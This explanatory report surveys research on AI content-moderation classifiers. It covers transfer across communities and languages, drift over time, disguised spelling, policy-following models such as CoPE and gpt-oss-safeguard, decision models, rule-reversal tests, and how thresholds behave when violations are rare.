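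Zhan and colleagues found no clear evidence that models transferred better between communities with similar rules or descriptions, or that the communities' relative size mattered. Of the 135 correlations they tested, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. A model trained on r/politics worked best for r/IAmA, and models trained on r/nba and r/aww, a community for pictures of cute animals, were among the best for r/movies. A community choosing a model would therefore have to test the candidates on its own labelled comments. Two hundred labels would be enough to reject the poor models, but the margin of error, about seven points either way, would be too large to show which of the better ones was best.

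The test disadvantaged the borrowed models in one way, because their prompts contained their original community's rules while GPT-4o received the target community's rules. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the target's rules were unavailable, but even a new forum usually has some.

On r/AskReddit, seven versions of Mistral NeMo trained on other communities did better than the version trained on r/AskReddit itself. That version was weak, perhaps because r/AskReddit's removals follow no pattern that a model could learn from the comments. If so, labels from a more consistent community may be more useful than a forum's own.

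### Another language

HIPPO's base model can read many languages, but after the full English training it classified hate speech in other languages worse than the untrained model did when prompted. A version trained on just 1,000 examples from each dataset did about as well as the untrained model on ordinary classification tasks and generally better on the multilingual HateCheck tests. A little English training seems to teach the model the task, while hundreds of thousands of examples seem to make it rely too heavily on how hate is expressed in English.

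The fully trained model did worst in Arabic and Hindi. It was notably poor at recognising slurs, which rarely translate, but remained almost perfect on harmless sentences. HIPPO's developers suggest that models are better at recognising non-toxic text, but a model that rarely flags anything in an unfamiliar language will miss most hate and still score well on harmless sentences.

How well a prompt works can depend on the language it is written in. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same instructions in Chinese and in English. GPT-4o detected 73% of Chinese insults with disguised spelling when instructed in Chinese and 44% when instructed in English. A platform can test a translated policy with little effort before it collects labels.

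Training data in the target language usually helps. In a multilingual comparison by Ghorbanpour and colleagues, fine-tuned encoders outperformed prompted models on most datasets of real posts. In Roman Urdu, Zubair and colleagues raised Mistral 7B's F1 score from 0.56 to 0.67 by adding examples to the prompt. LoRA training had reached 0.82 in an earlier study by the same group, though the two studies were designed differently. For a language without enough labels, a prompt in that language with a few local examples is a better starting point than a classifier trained heavily on English.

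### Posts from later years

New slang and events can make a trained classifier out of date even if its community and policy stay the same. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers performed much worse on text written long before or after their training data.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from Singapore written between 2017 and 2022. They included prompted models, such as GPT-4o, and encoders fine-tuned on hate speech. Most models' F1 scores for detecting hateful posts fell. GPT-4o's dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, and that of a RoBERTa encoder trained on deliberately difficult examples dropped from 0.42 to 0.33.

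Much of this decline comes from the mix of posts in the test set. The published scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 30% in 2022, and F1 on hateful posts tends to fall as they become rarer. The scores also imply that GPT-4o caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of other posts it wrongly flagged rose from 30% to about 36%. If neither rate had changed, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.64. RoBERTa's recall fell from 27% to about 23%. The 2017 sample seems to contain only about 120 posts, so these changes are weak evidence that the models do worse on newer posts. RoBERTa's low recall in every year may be due more to the unfamiliar community than to the date.

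In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning. This changed GPT-4o's label for 9.4% of the sentences, and the labels from four fine-tuned RoBERTa encoders for 3.5% to 6.5%. Training on older text therefore didn't make these encoders more sensitive to new words than GPT-4o. But only about 20 of the sentences appear to have been hateful, so the test shows more about whether models label harmless text consistently than about whether they detect new insults.

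### Disguised spelling

Some users change their spelling to avoid moderation. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote rules that imitate the disguises people use in Korean, such as similar-sounding syllables, look-alike symbols and words in another script. An English equivalent is "h@te sp33ch".

XLM-R, a multilingual encoder that already had some training on toxic text, had an F1 score of 56.8 on disguised Korean text before further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on ordinary Korean sentences lowered that score to 53.7, although it scored 95.1 on ordinary text. Fine-tuning it on disguised sentences instead gave scores of 89.6 on disguised text and 96.3 on ordinary text. Small encoders trained on disguised sentences came close to GPT-4.1 with five examples in its prompt, or beat it.

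The training and test sentences used the same disguise rules, so the score of 89.6 measures how well the encoder handles the kinds of disguise it was trained on. A new kind could still get past it.

Yang and colleagues tried a much smaller remedy for disguised Chinese. They either put ten examples per disguise in GPT-4o mini's prompt or fine-tuned the model on 10 to 40 examples:

| GPT-4o mini | Split characters caught | Initials caught | Emoji caught | Harmless texts flagged |
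|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples per disguise in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

The fine-tuned models caught nearly all the harmful texts but also flagged almost a third of the harmless ones. Native speakers who checked the models' explanations found that, with both methods, the models often classified a text correctly despite misinterpreting its disguised words. The models had apparently learned to flag odd text without learning to decode it.

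Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in the Korean experiment by using thousands of training examples and pairing each disguised insult with a harmless counterpart disguised by the same rules. The model therefore couldn't identify insults from the disguise alone. When a new spelling appears on the forum, adding a few examples to the prompt is the safer first response. Training makes sense once moderators have collected many cases, including harmless comments with the same spelling.

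### Keeping a trained model current

The simplest way to deal with an ageing classifier is to retrain it on recent labels at fixed intervals. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) includes a year-long example from an online forum, though the classifier's task was not to detect harmful content. With retraining every 13 weeks, AUROC jumped to about 0.80 after each update but fell quickly, and it was mostly between 0.65 and 0.70. This suggests that quarterly retraining was too infrequent for that task.

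*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to retrain a model. The software compares each new batch of comments with an earlier one and triggers retraining if it finds a large change in the wording, attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, its estimates of toxicity or the toxic comments it misses. Several signals are needed because a new insult used in one comment in a thousand would barely alter the overall wording.

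The update uses LoRA and a selected set of recent comments:

- 35% are toxic comments that the model is likely to miss
- 25% are likely misses that concern identity groups
- 25% are harmless comments that it is likely to flag
- 15% are comments on which it is uncertain

The share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset. Accuracy also improved, so the model did not simply flag more comments. The larger gain on the different dataset suggests that a change of source hurt this model more than the passage of time.

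Selecting the first three groups requires knowing which recent comments are toxic. In the experiment, these labels already existed, but a platform would have to get them from reviewers or appeals, or rely on rougher signals. The method therefore reduces training work more than labelling work.

Training on a mix of datasets can also prepare a model for change. HIPPO outperformed its single-dataset versions on 14 of 17 tasks, although the average gain was small. The withheld-data results suggest that the mix should include some labelled examples from the new community.

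### A rewritten policy

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, studied a policy change at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. Their dataset contains 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, some with images or video, sorted into four levels of risk. The new policy changed the labels of 10,000 posts, so a classifier that had reproduced every old label would now be wrong about a fifth of the dataset.

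The CaseLaw system stores the moderation policy in a library of decided cases rather than in the model's weights. A fixed model first summarises a new post and copies out its most suspicious phrases. Software then finds the 16 most similar of the library's 40,000 cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its current label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. When the policy changes, moderators edit the labels in the library and leave the models unchanged.

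Lu and colleagues report that CaseLaw beat prompting and fine-tuning under both the old and the new policy, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% for individual risk levels. CaseLaw doesn't need a training run, but it still needs new labels. If the labels changed for a fifth of the cases in its library, as they did in the dataset, someone would have to find and correct about 8,000 labels. Engineers could also use those corrected labels to retrain an ordinary classifier.

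How much time this saves depends on which step is slow. Ahmed and colleagues write that a policy change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training when the policy is stored in a model's weights. For posts with images or video, they instead use two models. The first describes the post in words, and the second applies the policy to that description. A new policy requires retraining only the second model, which handles text alone and takes fewer resources to train. This approach also still requires labelling.

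Editing a prompt avoids both steps, because one sentence permitting sarcasm about newcomers covers every such comment. But the model may not follow that sentence. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 often failed to change its answer when the criterion changed. The forum should try the new wording on comments whose correct label has changed and on some whose label has not. If the forum's classifier was more accurate than the prompt before the change, the forum can use the prompt for the affected comments while moderators relabel the training data.

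Another possibility is to include the policy in the training input, so that engineers can replace it later without retraining. This works only if the policy varies during training. When every example contains the same rules, the rules don't help identify violations, and the model can reach a low loss without using them. Zhan and colleagues trained each of their Reddit models with only one community's rules in its prompts. A model would need training on many policies, and preferably on the same comment with different labels under different rules, to learn that the answer depends on the policy.

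## Models trained to apply any written policy

The maker of a policy-following model gives it this kind of varied training. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and the text's label under that policy. A platform can then change its policy without retraining the model.

The bicycle comment could appear in the training data twice, with opposite labels:

| Policy | Label for the bicycle comment |
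|---|---|
| "Remove any statement or hint that people of some nationality are dishonest, dangerous or inferior. A hint counts even if it contains no slur." | Violation |
| "Remove slurs and threats aimed at people for their nationality. Leave up all other remarks about nationality." | Permitted |

If a model ignores the policy, its best prediction for both examples in this pair is a 0.5 probability of a violation. This gives an average loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, which training can reduce only by making the model's answer depend on the policy.

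### Contradictory policies

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call this contradictory example training. They used it to build a model, also named CoPE, for the moderation company Zentropi. The model covers seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each subject, they wrote a moderately strict policy, then added or removed prohibited categories and exceptions to make four others, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five small variations of each policy, for example by removing one protected group. The same text could therefore have different labels under as many as 25 policies.

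This works only if the policies are clear. Under a vague rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", a model could get most labels right from a general sense of what is offensive. To find vague passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues used a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, rewrote the policy in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both versions.
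3. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed, then clarified the policy.

They repeated these steps until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. The procedure saves a lot of human labelling, but it can't reveal a mistake that SafetyKit makes under both wordings, because nobody reviews labels that match.

Chakrabarti and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter for Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. CoPE receives a policy and a text and answers with a single token, 1 or 0. They tested it on texts and policy variations that they had kept out of training:

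| Test (F1) | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |
| Hate speech, ETHOS dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, in every row. But the labels in the first five tests came from the same process as CoPE's training labels, so CoPE could also have learned the labelling habits of SafetyKit and the reviewers. On ETHOS, which comes from other researchers, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o. Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed set of harm categories, came within a point of both, so a high score on ETHOS is weak evidence that a model follows the policy it is given.

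The unseen policies were also variations of policies used in training, so the results suggest that CoPE can apply a new hate-speech policy that is stricter or looser than those it has seen, but they don't show that it can apply a rule on an unfamiliar subject, such as fake product reviews. The paper also doesn't compare CoPE with the same Gemma model trained on one policy per subject, so it is unclear how much the contradictions helped.

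CoPE gives only yes-or-no answers, and its makers trained and tested it only in English. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. ROOST, a nonprofit that maintains open-source moderation tools, warns in its documentation that Zentropi's classifiers perform significantly worse outside US English. ROOST recommends a policy with a short overview, definitions of key terms, guidance on ambiguous language, and lists of what each label includes and excludes.

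### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's policy-following models write out their reasoning before they give a label. The company released two of them in October 2025 as gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They are open versions of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI began building that tool with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model when its judgement matched human experts'.

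OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models with the general models they started from:

| Model | All policies correct, internal test | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
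| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

In the internal test, the model received several policies at once and had to label the text correctly under all of them, so a score of 46% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right in about 47% of cases. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were.

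Policy training added 14 points to the larger model's score on the internal test, but less than three on either public dataset. The public labels probably follow a widely shared idea of harm, which the general model had already learned, while the internal labels depended on the details of OpenAI's policies. The internal gain may also have been larger because the test policies resembled the ones used in training. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test policies out of the training data, so the 14 points may overstate the benefit for a platform with very different rules.

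OpenAI gives two limitations of these models. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still perform better, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. The models can also need a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run them on everything a platform receives. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should examine.

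The written reasoning needs checking too. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. A moderator should compare it with the actual rules before pasting it into a reply to an appeal.

### Exceptions and invented rules

An outside test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), found that gpt-oss-safeguard had great difficulty with rules that depend on one another. The benchmark pairs each of 1,000 chatbot conversations, in ten domains including privacy, fraud and discrimination, with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

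The easiest policies contain about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, which bring the average to about 29 rules. In the neighbourhood forum's policy, an exception might allow jokes about visiting teams in match threads, and a condition might withdraw that permission if the joke names a forum member. The hardest policies express rules of this kind in invented concepts, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

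The table gives the share of conversations for which the model named the exact set of broken rules:

| Model and set-up | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
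| FlexGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model almost never got the full set right once the policy contained exceptions, but it recovered to 42% when it judged one rule at a time. Judging rules separately takes about 29 model calls per conversation instead of one. The benchmark's software also picked out the context relevant to each rule, which a platform would have to do itself. FlexGuard and DynaGuard, two smaller models that accept custom rules, did badly even with this help.

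Naming every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to remove a post, and errors in the benchmark's labels also lower the scores. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and chose the labels by majority vote, and human experts checked a sample. If 2% of the labels for a 29-rule policy were wrong, only about 56% of conversations would have all 29 labels right. But wrong labels affect every model, so they can't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard fell to 2% while GPT-5.5 still scored 35%.

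More reasoning helped mainly with the harder policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high barely changed its score for partial matches on separate rules, but added 5.5 points on exceptions and conditions and 14.5 on invented concepts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* similarly recommends using the company's model in a fast mode for standard safety categories and a reasoning mode for complex or unfamiliar policies.

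### The decision models of autumn 2026

A decision model processes a message once and returns a probability for each option, without producing any reasoning. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, give the example of a customer who was charged twice and wants a refund. The company needs to know which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether it asks for a refund, but it doesn't need any new text.

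In the open models that Iqbal and colleagues tested, each option has a letter, and software compares the logits of those letters at the point where the answer would begin. If z_k is the logit of option k's letter, then

p(option k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum covers all the options. This extends the yes-or-no formula for ordinary prompting to more options, so software can get probabilities from a general language model in the same way. An audit of 28 early papers on decision models, which Iqbal and colleagues cite, found no independent evidence that these models are more accurate than general models used like this.

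TypeSafe AI released the first well-known decision model, Jev, in September 2026. OpenAI and Amazon soon followed with competing models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026). Jev is a general-purpose model that customers use over the internet. Its answers vary slightly from run to run. When Iqbal and colleagues sent it the same 500 texts from each dataset four times, it chose the same option every time for 96.4% to 99.8% of them, depending on the dataset, but often with different probabilities. A comment close to the threshold could therefore pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

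Two later decision models are meant for moderation. Musubi, a moderation company, released one of them, PolicyLM-1.7B, in October 2026. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as fast enough for live chat. It takes a written policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories in one pass. Сизов reports Musubi's claim that the model applies a policy to a message in under 50 milliseconds and needs no retraining when the policy changes. These are the maker's claims, and they are about speed and convenience, not accuracy.

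CoPE-B-S1, also from October 2026, is Zentropi's version. Zentropi says in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) that the model can apply many policies in one pass. This is difficult because a model's answer to one question can influence its answer to the next in the same prompt. Zentropi says it trained the model to keep its answers independent, but still suggests repeating uncertain decisions one at a time before taking sensitive action.

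Zentropi also measures how well models follow rules, with a benchmark of its own that it calls policy steerability. CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, up from 0.634 for the company's previous text model, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists other models:

| Model | Zentropi's steerability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 |
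| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 |
| Jev | 0.622 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 |

Llama Guard 4's score is plausible, since it was built around fixed categories. Claude Opus 4.6's low score is more surprising, because its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, named the exact set of broken rules in 58% of the easiest *SafePyramid* cases, more than GPT-5.5 did. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is a reason for outside replication. A company that designs both a model and its benchmark may also build the same idea of a good policy into both.

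Jev has independent results on moderation data, but its scores on Facebook's hate-speech rules and on HateXplain were modest. PolicyLM and CoPE-B-S1 appear to have no published accuracy tests on moderation data from anyone but their makers.

### What decision training adds

Researchers can tell whether decision training improves a model only by comparing it with its base model. Iqbal and colleagues did this for two open decision models, giving each pair the same prompts and reading their answers the same way. Nimble-9B offers the cleaner comparison because it differs from Qwen3.5-9B only by a LoRA adapter trained on 2,676 artificial examples. The maker of Tev1-4B retrained all of its base model's weights and hasn't published full details of the training.

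| Model (macro-F1) | HateXplain | Financial sentiment | Home-assistant requests | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.7 | 74.9 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Nimble-9B | 47.0 | 62.9 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.1 | 63.5 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| Tev1-4B | 45.8 | 73.5 | 89.5 | 88.9 |

On HateXplain, the only moderation dataset, decision training did not significantly change either model's macro-F1. It improved Tev1's calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 24.7 to 21.4 percentage points, though the gap is still large. Nimble's calibration did not change significantly.

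Decision training lowered Nimble's score on financial news by 12 points. Nimble labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, compared with 159 for its base model. Tev1's apparent 10-point gain on the same task came from the prompt, because Iqbal and colleagues had given both 4-billion-parameter models Tev1's own prompt format, which the base model handled badly. In two ordinary formats, the base model scored about 72 and 73, and Tev1's advantage disappeared. Nimble still scored below its base model in every format.

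These results are a reason not to assume that a model sold for making decisions will make better ones. They don't show whether training on contradictory policies works, because each test option had only a one-sentence description that stayed the same throughout a dataset. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss addresses that question more directly, though OpenAI made both models.

### Changing the rule to see if the label changes

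A high score under one policy can't distinguish a model that applies the rule from one that falls back on a learned idea of harm. A better test reverses the rule. The forum could use two comments and two policies, even though it would never adopt the second policy:

| Comment | Remove attacks on nationalities, allow criticism of governments | Remove criticism of governments, allow attacks on nationalities |
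|---|---|---|
| "Three new families from across the border on our street. Better count the bicycles." | Violation | Permitted |
| "The government across the border couldn't organise a bus queue." | Permitted | Violation |

A model that applied an ordinary definition of harm would flag the bicycle comment and leave the other one up under either policy, so it would label both comments correctly under the first policy and both incorrectly under the second. Each comment and each policy appears once with each label, so neither alone is enough to predict the answer. Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16.

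Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built 200 sets of this kind about regulations such as data protection. One rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, while its opposite requires the company to keep data for at least 90 days. Latent Policy Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model designed to apply custom rules, got all four answers right in 1% of the sets. A general language model that had to answer in a single token got none of the sets right. When the general model could reason step by step, it got 74% of a sample of 40 sets right, with a margin of error from 59% to 85%.

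In a separate test, the researchers replaced the rule that a text had broken with one that permitted the same conduct. Latent Policy Guard correctly identified the position of the relevant rule more than 90% of the time but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, so a model can evidently cite the right rule without applying it.

The study doesn't prove that every fast model ignores its policy, because Sadhu and colleagues didn't test CoPE, PolicyLM, Jev or gpt-oss-safeguard, and their test sets required comparing numbers, which may be especially hard without written reasoning. But it shows why ordinary benchmarks aren't enough to tell whether a model uses its policy. On DynaBench, a benchmark of custom rules, a classifier that only counted words and never received the policy had an AUROC of 0.98.

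Stronger general models can also fail such a test. GPT-5.2 often did when Zhang, Peng and Loftin kept the text the same but changed the criterion.

The reverse check is to change a detail that should not matter. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compares requests about China with similar requests about other places. Perplexity's decision model, which is based on Qwen, rated the requests about China as more worth restricting, by 16 points out of 100. This is a vendor's claim, since Leybovich's company, Hirundo, offers a patch for the problem. The requests were also not social media posts. Still, the forum could easily copy the method by changing the nationality in a set of comments and counting how many labels change.

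A small trial can expose an obvious failure. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) describes an hour-long workshop, run with Musubi, in which participants tested several open models on one section of their own rules and three to five examples. Estimating an error rate takes far more examples. The forum might collect 100 comments whose label a rule change should reverse and 100 whose label should stay the same, then count how often the model labels a comment correctly under both versions. It should also reword the policy without changing its meaning, because a model whose labels change with every edit isn't following the rules either.

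### Can one model replace many classifiers?

Policy-following models are most attractive when labels are scarce or there are many rules. A platform with 1,000 communities that needed 500 labels for each would need half a million labels to train separate classifiers. With a policy-following model, it would need 1,000 written policies and enough labels to test them. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that this turns moderation from a machine-learning problem into a policy-writing one, and that far more people in the field know how to write policies than how to train models.

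Writing a policy clear enough for such a model takes considerable work, however. Contradictory example training needs policies that different readers apply with at least 0.9 agreement, and a rule such as "Be civil" is very unlikely to meet that standard. The forum could use binocular labelling to improve its rules, by labelling a few hundred comments under two wordings of the policy and clarifying whatever makes the labels differ. That would reveal vague wording, but not unwritten customs such as the one about jokes in match threads. A classifier trained on past decisions still handles those customs better.

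The evidence suggests that dedicated classifiers are more accurate when good labels are plentiful. OpenAI concedes this about its own model, and on HateXplain a DeBERTa encoder needed only 100 to 250 labels to outperform Jev. But the HateXplain comparison is a poor test of policy-following because Jev never received the annotators' guidelines. The tests of CoPE use detailed policies but include no classifier trained for a single policy.

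A fair experiment would start with a detailed policy and labels that experts agree on. It would compare a policy-following model with encoders trained on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 of those labels, then change several rules and compare them again before and after retraining the encoders. The encoders might well be more accurate before the change and less accurate after it, until someone relabels the data. The length of that delay and the number of posts the platform misjudges in the meantime would matter as much as the difference in accuracy.

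A platform can also combine the methods by fine-tuning an open policy-following model on its own labels. This could teach the model local customs while keeping the policy in its input. But the new examples should include some comments labelled under altered rules, or the model may learn to rely less on the policy's wording. The platform can check for this with the rule-reversal test.

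## Scores, thresholds and rare violations

Prompted models, trained classifiers and policy-following models can all score each comment, and the platform has to decide how high a score justifies action. This choice is hardest when violations are rare, because even a small error rate on permitted comments produces many wrong flags.

### One million comments

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 1%, or 10,000, break its rules. Its classifier catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted comments. That gives 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so precision is only 14%. In general, with a base rate π, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f (the share of permitted comments that the classifier flags),

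precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For 90% precision at the same recall, the platform can afford only about 890 wrong flags among 990,000 permitted comments, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. A balanced test set makes the difference almost invisible:

| False-alarm rate, at 80% recall | Wrong flags per million comments | Precision when 1% violate | Precision on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 14% | 94% |
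| 1% | 9,900 | 45% | 99% |
| 0.09% | 891 | 90% | 99.9% |

A balanced test set is also usually too small to measure such low rates. If it has 500 permitted comments and the classifier flags none of them, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean a precision of 57% in ordinary traffic. When violations are rarer, the false-alarm rate must be even lower to keep the same precision. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a study from Pinterest, calculates that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

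Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured the problem on 240,000 random tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and only 0.7% were hateful. The detectors' average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on the test sentences of HateCheck. Part of this drop comes from the rarity of hate speech, since random scores would give an average precision equal to the base rate. But the random tweets also contained many more insults than hate speech, and the detectors confused the two. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample of 20,000 were offensive but not hateful.

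Trained detectors nearly always did better than prompted ones in this study. On the French tweets, Google's Perspective had an average precision of 37.7%, compared with 7.3% for a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. The prompted models have only 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the gap may be smaller now.

Newer models still flag too much by default. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified comments from news sites. Crowd workers had judged about 7.6% of the comments toxic, but Haiku flagged 22% and Sonnet 27%. Even if Haiku had caught every toxic comment, its precision would have been at most 35%.

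A stricter threshold helped only partly, because it changes how many comments a model flags but not how the model ranks them. Yue had both models rate comments from 0 to 100, then flagged only as many of the highest-rated comments as the crowd had called toxic. The false-alarm rate was then 5%, but the models caught only 37% to 38% of the toxic comments. Most comments had just four raters, so some of these errors are probably disagreements among people. Others are clear mistakes. Haiku, for instance, called a friendly recommendation of an article toxic when it addressed "you", but not when it referred to "they". At its default setting, it flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%.

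### Which error costs more

The best threshold, and even the best model, depends on what each kind of error costs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared moderation models on seven balanced benchmarks and combined their errors in one formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

The weight λ is the number of wrong flags that count as much as one missed violation. OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5 32B flagged 19% and missed 9%. When 1% of texts are harmful and λ is 1, the weighted error per text is about 0.10 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen, so OLMo scores better even though it misses over half the violations.

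But a program that flags nothing would have a weighted error of only 0.01, so treating the two errors as equally bad makes little sense when violations are rare. If a missed violation counts 100 times as much as a wrong flag (λ = 100), the weighted error is 1.00 for flagging nothing, 0.64 for OLMo and 0.27 for Qwen. A λ of 100 may well be reasonable for threats of violence, but it probably isn't for off-topic advertisements.

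### Where a score comes from

A platform can get a score from a trained encoder by converting the number s from its output layer to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). With a generative model, the platform can compare the probabilities of the label tokens, such as "yes" and "no", prompt the model to state its confidence, or run the same prompt several times and use the share of "violation" answers. If the neighbourhood forum gets "violation" in three out of five answers about the bicycle comment, the score is 0.6.

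The last two methods give coarse scores. Five answers allow only six different scores, and a model that states its confidence tends to reuse a few round numbers. If 3% of permitted comments share the highest stated confidence, a threshold can bring the false-alarm rate down to 1% only by flagging nothing.

For all six general models that Hu tested, token probabilities were the best guide to which decisions were likely to be wrong, and agreement across five answers was less reliable. Stated confidence, however, was closer to the models' actual accuracy. Some commercial reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 mini, don't provide token probabilities, so platforms can't always use them.

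A score also depends on the prompt. Hu had models answer "(A)" to flag a text and "(B)" to leave it up, then swapped the letters. In four of twelve tests, the swap changed a model's main error from wrongly flagging texts to wrongly leaving them up, or the reverse. A platform that edits its answer format should therefore choose its threshold again.

### Reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

A model that reasons before answering computes the label's probability after writing its reasoning. If the reasoning about the bicycle comment ends with "so this breaks the rule", the next word will almost certainly be "yes", however doubtful the case was at the start. The probability then mostly reflects how well the label fits the reasoning. Most scores end up near 0 or 1, even when the label is wrong, which leaves few scores in between to help choose a threshold.

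Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, followed this process token by token. For one harmless chatbot message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. They also measured how many unsafe texts models caught when the threshold limited false alarms to 1%. The table shows averages over nine safety tests for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

| Source of the score | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
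|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned for safety caught 40.0% of violations without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. If 1% of content were in violation, about 29% of the items flagged without reasoning and 12% of those flagged with it would be actual violations, so a 1% false-alarm rate would still be too high for automatic removal.

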